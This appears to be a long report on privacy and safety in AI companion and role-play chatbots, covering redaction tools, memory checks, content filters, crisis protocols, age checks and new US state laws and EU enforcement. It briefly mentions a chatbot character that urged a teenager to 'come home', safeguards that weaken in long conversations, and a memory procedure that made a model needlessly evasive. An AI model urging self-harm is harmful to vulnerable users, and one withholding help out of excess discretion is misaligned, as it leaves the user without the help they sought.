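*Rescriber* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a browser extension that highlights personal details in a message before the user sends it. The user can replace a detail with a placeholder, so that "Alex" becomes NAME1, or with something vaguer, so that a street address becomes "near Central Park". When the chatbot replies, the extension puts the original details back on the user's screen, so the conversation reads normally even though the company receives only the placeholders.

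The extension would defeat its own purpose if it sent messages to another company to check them. The researchers therefore compared a version using Llama 3 8B, a model small enough to run on a home computer, with one using the much larger GPT-4o. Twelve ChatGPT users tried both versions on a prompt from the researchers and on one of their own. Both versions reduced unnecessary disclosure in every prompt. The GPT-4o version found more details, but users liked the two about equally.

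*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) tested a warning panel in an imitation of ChatGPT. If a message contained a name, address or similar detail, the panel held the message back and offered to remove the detail, generalise it or replace it with a fake one. Ten computer science students used the chatbot for tasks such as drafting emails, first without the panel and then, one to four days later, with it. In the first session, they concentrated on the tasks and gave little thought to privacy. In the second, they protected more personal information, both by using the panel and by editing messages themselves.

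Every student used the panel in the second session, so practice may explain some of the change. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) used the same order. Nezhad and colleagues wrote the task materials and built the software to recognise every name and address in them, so their study tests how people respond to warnings and not how well software finds personal details.

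These tools mainly catch personally identifiable information (PII). Nezhad and colleagues mention another tool, Casper, that also warns about sensitive topics. It might have prompted the innkeeper from Whitby to pause before she said she preferred women. But she wanted to tell someone, and although a warning could have reminded her that a company would keep the message, she still couldn't have confided in the merchant without telling the company.

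### Real people in invented stories

Redaction is harder in fiction because software can't distinguish real people's names from invented ones. Redacting every name turns a story about Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson into one about NAME1 and NAME2, so the model can't draw on its training about either character. But if the tool leaves all names in, a user who writes erotica about a neighbour called James sends James's name to the company.

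Fake names are a better compromise. If the tool changes James to Arron throughout, the story still works, and a tool like Rescriber could show the user "James" on screen. This suits private individuals, whose names mean nothing to the model, but a famous character such as Sherlock Holmes has to keep his name. Only the user knows which names belong to private individuals, so the tool would have to ask about each new name once and store the answer on the user's device. Neither research team set out to test its tool on fiction, and people absorbed in a story may well click through the questions without reading them.

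A fake name also leaves the plot unchanged, so it would not hide the innkeeper's quarrel from her brother.

### Deleting chats and keeping them out of training

Keeping chats only briefly protects all the information in them, including metadata if the company deletes that too, because nobody can steal or sell a chat that no longer exists. A California Assembly document on an earlier version of the state's new law on children and chatbots defined an "ephemeral mode", in which the operator permanently deletes a conversation within 48 hours. The final law does not contain the term.

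Many role-players would refuse a mode that deletes their chats, because they would lose the story. Safety can also require keeping chats. Under the final law, an operator must keep certain conversations about self-harm for at least three years, because parents and investigators may need them.

Excluding a chat from training is less disruptive because the user keeps the story. Nezhad and colleagues note that ChatGPT trains on users' content by default and that earlier research found the opt-out hard to find. When their panel displayed the setting beside the warning, more students noticed and used it. But opting out of training doesn't stop staff from reading a chat, intruders from stealing it, or a bankrupt company from selling it.

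### What a character should bring up again

A chatbot character with a memory can bring up a user's confession weeks later. Guo, He and Quan (2026, *Before Bringing It Up*) interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters, eight of them specifically about memory.

Users generally wanted characters to remember. One liked it when a character silently put the user's hand in his pocket, repeating a gesture from an earlier scene. Most complaints were about characters remembering at the wrong time. One character broke off a life-or-death conflict to soothe a remembered fear of thunder. Another kept returning to the details of a painful experience even though the user had tried to change the subject. In a third case, a character's school grades had improved over two years in the story, but the AI went back to treating him as a poor student.

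One user wanted the character to ask before using a memory, and others wanted to inspect, correct or delete what the service had stored. Guo and colleagues therefore distinguish between permission to keep information, permission to use it in a given situation and permission to mention it openly. The woman from Whitby might be happy for the merchant to remember the quarrel within the story, but not to bring it up when she logs in to talk about her day.

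The researchers turned these findings into a procedure called Reconsider, a set of written instructions that has the model check each memory before replying:

1. **Validity.** Whose information is it, and is it still true?
2. **Permission.** Has the user closed the subject or asked the character to check first?
3. **Value.** Would the reply be worse without it?
4. **Timing.** Is there a reason to use it now?
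5. **Scope.** Does it support what the model is about to infer? One bad night does not define a personality.

The model then ignores the memory, uses it to shape the reply without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks the user a question that does not reveal it. The first check is particularly useful in role-play, where a model can easily confuse facts about the player with facts about the character.

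Five models answered 80 invented scenarios with and without Reconsider, and two other models judged the 400 pairs of replies. One judge preferred the Reconsider reply more often than the ordinary one by 15 percentage points, and the other by 23 points. No users judged the replies, and the two judges often disagreed.

Much of the benefit may also have come from general advice about conversation. On two of the models, DeepSeek and Claude, Reconsider's lead was about 20 points over a short set of basic rules, but 6 to 8 points over its own instructions with only the parts about memory removed.

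Reconsider also sometimes made a model too discreet. A user who had mentioned a delayed project and a lease renewal said that "that thing" was disturbing their sleep. One model replied that it could not tell what they meant and brought up neither worry.

More discreet replies do not guarantee privacy, because the model still receives every memory. Guo and colleagues describe their checks as instructions, not enforced access control. In Zhang's tests with secrets in games, the reliable method was to withhold the information from the model.

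### Filters and false alarms

Filters on both sides of a conversation address harmful content, but BlenderBot 3's did much worse with real users than in tests.

Long role-play also makes false alarms common. The Character.AI sessions that Zhang and colleagues collected averaged about 100 messages. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and its mistakes are independent, it will interrupt 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%, of harmless sessions of that length. With an error rate of 0.1%, it would still interrupt about 10%. In practice, mistakes would cluster in violent stories, so war stories might become unplayable while romances were rarely interrupted.

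An operator can make the filter more lenient, but it will then miss more harmful content. A filter that checks one line at a time would not flag the message in which the chatbot character urged Sewell Setzer to come home. A second, slower check of the whole conversation could help with both problems by allowing the sword fight and detecting what "home" had come to mean.

### Leaving character in a crisis

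When a user seems to be at risk of suicide, the service can stop the story, drop the character and direct the user to people who can help. But it is hard to tell a suicidal player from someone who is playing a suicidal soldier. The service could ask, out of character, whether the user is talking about themselves. Some people in danger would say no, so the operator should probably show a helpline either way. This would interrupt someone who really is playing a soldier for a few seconds. Live role-players already accept similar interruptions, since many groups agree on a word that stops the scene.

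Most of the legal rules require less than this. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, bars operators from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol to prevent content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users who express such thoughts to crisis services. The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* already imposed a similar requirement. Neither law requires the character to stop talking, so an operator could display a helpline number and let the queen go on pleading with Sewell as a lover, as long as her lines did not promote self-harm.

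Oregon's new law goes further by requiring operators to use clinical expertise to decide what else the AI should do if someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). This matters in role-play because a user can dismiss the crisis resources and resume the scene.

Safeguards of this kind may weaken as a conversation goes on. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its own safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. The failures that Lu and colleagues, and Juneja and Lomidze, found with simulated users also suggest that an operator can't leave the model to decide when to break character.

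From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. But a higher number could result from better detection, more users in danger or more false alarms about soldiers, so the count will not measure whether the referrals helped.

### Reminders that the character is an AI

Periodic reminders protect people who have begun to believe the character is real. SB 243 requires a general notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking they were talking to a human. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them, at least every three hours of continuing use, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

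Character.AI's users spent about two hours a day on the service, so a typical user would never have seen a reminder that appears only every three hours. Washington's law, *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026), requires a notice at the start of every interaction and then at least every three hours, or every hour for minors.

Washington also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, even when a user asks, or otherwise contradicting the notice. Tobey and colleagues point out that this rule covers adults as well as minors, whereas several other states apply it only to minors. It would prevent the most harmful kind of confusion. But an innkeeper character who mentions her childhood also implies that she is human, and the text is unclear on whether a line that is plainly part of the story counts.

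Reminders do little for users like Ayrin, who never believed that the character was real. Several states also forbid chatbots from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, which would cover many of the therapist characters on Character.AI. However, these bans do not by themselves stop a character from promising to keep a secret.

### Age checks

Age checks keep minors away from characters meant for adults, but they can also require users to reveal who they are. A player who uses only her character's name in the role-play may still have to show the company her face or passport before she can start.

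California's new law, known as Adam's Law, lets operators either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that users would enter their age when setting up a phone, and its operating system would then give each app an age bracket, such as 13 to 15, but not the date of birth. For people who use a web browser, draft rules would permit facial analysis, government identification or cryptographic methods that confirm only whether someone is a minor. Ticking a box that says "I am 18" would not be enough.

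New York passed its own law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which also protects users' privacy during the check. Operators must offer more than one method of checking, including at least one that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They must delete the information immediately afterwards, unless another law requires them to keep it.

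Operators have a poor record on age checks. Replika's terms excluded minors, but the company had no age check until February 2023, as datepersonale.md's *Administrative fine of 5 million euros* reports. Italian regulators found several faults in the one it introduced later.

### Interruptions and laxer services

Critics of these measures argue that interruptions spoil the fiction and may drive people to services with fewer safeguards. Switching is easy. Several of Guo and colleagues' interviewees had moved between services, and some had used "tavern" tools, which let people run their own characters. One had connected such tools directly to a commercial model. People who do this may no longer get a companion service's reminders and age checks, although any safety training the model has still applies. WildChat's researchers likewise suspected that some people had used their service to avoid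 being banned by OpenAI.

None of this shows how many people leave because of a particular safeguard. The interviewees may have switched for better writing or a longer memory. The objection is much stronger for some safeguards than others. A filter that interrupts most war stories gives players good reason to leave, but an hourly line of text probably does not, and keeping chats out of training doesn't interrupt the story.

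### State laws from January 2027

Tobey and colleagues counted 12 states with companion chatbot laws on 1 September 2026. All 12 require operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a crisis protocol. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Washington's and Oregon's begin on 1 January (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws*).

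Since then California and New York have each added a stricter law for minors. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law on 10 September, and GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed her state's law on 28 October, as LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

| Law | Starts | Main rules for characters | Rules for chat data | Games |
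|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | AI notice if users would be misled; crisis protocol | None | Exempt if the bot can discuss only the game |
| California, Adam's Law | 1 January 2027, but mostly 1 July 2027 | For children, no simulated romance and no claim to be human or have emotions | No sale of children's data; memory off by default | Same exemption |
| New York, S. 9051-B | 1 January 2027 | For minors, no character that is human, alive or has human emotions | No use of a minor's personal matters after 12 hours or in a later session | No exemption |
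| Washington, HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Regular AI notices; no claim to be human; no simulated romance with minors | None | Exempt if the bot can discuss only the game |

Oregon also bars simulated romance and emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*.

Adam's Law is the most detailed of these laws. By default, a child can chat for no more than one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change this. Memory between conversations is off, though operators have more leeway with users aged 16 and 17, who may be able to reopen a saved story. If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must either notify a linked parent, unless that would endanger the child, or give the child direct access to a helpline. Penalties are up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation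 and $15,000 for an intentional one.

Adam's Law has two weaknesses. Independent audits begin by 2029, but companies with revenue below $500 million, probably including most dedicated role-play services, are exempt until 2032. California teenagers may also have less protection from January through June 2027 than they do now. The law repeals SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder and the measures against sexually explicit content. The repeal has no delayed date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements begin on 1 July.

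### Whether the law recognises fiction

None of these laws treats a user's fictional chats as a separate category. Adam's Law relies on California's general definition of personal information, which covers whatever someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer. An innkeeper's lines stored under a player's account fit that definition whether or not they are true. This is sensible, because a buyer or a thief can use them to embarrass the player either way. From July 2027, operators can't sell the lines if the player is a child. Adam's Law adds no such protection for adults, so it wouldn't have kept adults' chats out of the Character.AI sale.

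The game exemption comes closest to a rule for fiction, but it depends on what the bot is able to discuss, so a medieval setting alone is not enough. The bot must be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or to keep up a conversation on anything outside the game. A shopkeeper bot that can only sell swords would qualify, but a generative merchant that can comfort a grieving innkeeper probably would not, even though users are more likely to confide in the merchant.

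New York's law explicitly mentions fiction to close a loophole. It treats as unsafe any output suggesting that the AI is "a real or fictional individual or character" that is human, alive or has human emotions. An operator cannot offer such a character unless it has established that the user is an adult. Read literally, this bars teenagers from nearly every character in LIGHT, including nonhuman ones such as goblins, because they are presented as alive. Gluck told LaCasse that the prohibitions are broadly worded and that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins.

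The same law restricts the use of "matters personal to the user", and for this rule it does matter whether a scene is fictional. The merchant can bring up the innkeeper's quarrel next week if it was invented, but not if it happened to the player and she is 16. The operator can't know which, so the safe course is to drop the whole scene from the chatbot's memory. When Hochul signed the bill, she said that chatbots could no longer keep sensitive information about a minor's health. The text is narrower, since it restricts features that use such information but does not order operators to delete it.

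Treating fiction as fact can also create the kind of record that role-play was supposed to avoid. If a 15-year-old plays a suicidal soldier so convincingly that the operator notifies a parent under Adam's Law, the operator must preserve the scene for at least three years. Lawmakers may reasonably have preferred this to missing a child in danger.

Simon Chesterman (2026) points to a more basic problem in *AI companions are coming. Privacy rules are not ready*. He argues that data protection law concentrates on what companies collect, while companions can infer from tone and recurring themes that someone is lonely or depressed. He calls for "inference protection", meaning rules on whether a company may draw such conclusions and use them to influence the user. Such rules would suit role-play well, because a player who stays in character may state no facts about herself. California's general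 privacy law already provides some of this protection by counting inferences that a company uses to build a consumer's profile as personal information, but classifying them this way doesn't stop the company from drawing them.

### Italy's fine against Replika

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has enforced the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, against Luka, the American company behind Replika. In February 2023 it ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, and in April 2025 it fined the company €5 million. According to *AI*, from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, Luka broke rules including those on having a lawful basis for using data, informing users, collecting no more data than necessary, and building privacy into a product's design.

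The Garante also ordered Luka to make its data processing comply with the GDPR, and reserved the right to examine separately whether the company had a lawful basis for using personal data throughout the life of its AI system. That examination would include training, which none of the four state laws in the table directly limits. The Garante's announcement, also titled *AI*, indicates that Luka has challenged the decision in court.

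The GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person and makes no exception for fiction. What someone types to a Replika companion is therefore personal data if Luka, Replika's developer, can link it to them, even if they wrote it in character. The GDPR also gives extra protection to data about health and sex life. It is less clear how that protection applies to an invented illness or a character's desires, which may or may not be the user's own.

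### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 11 September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including Character.AI's parent company, to provide information about their chatbots. The orders concern the chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. According to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots* (2025), the companies must explain how they make money from engagement, develop and approve characters, and test for harm before and after release. The FTC also asked how they use and share personal information from conversations.

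The orders do not require any company to change its product, but the answers could fill a large gap in the evidence. Outside researchers mostly can't see how often filters fail in long conversations or what users do after a crisis notice, but the companies can. Publication may be slow, because the FTC often takes years to collect the information for such a study and approve a public report (DLA Piper, 2025).
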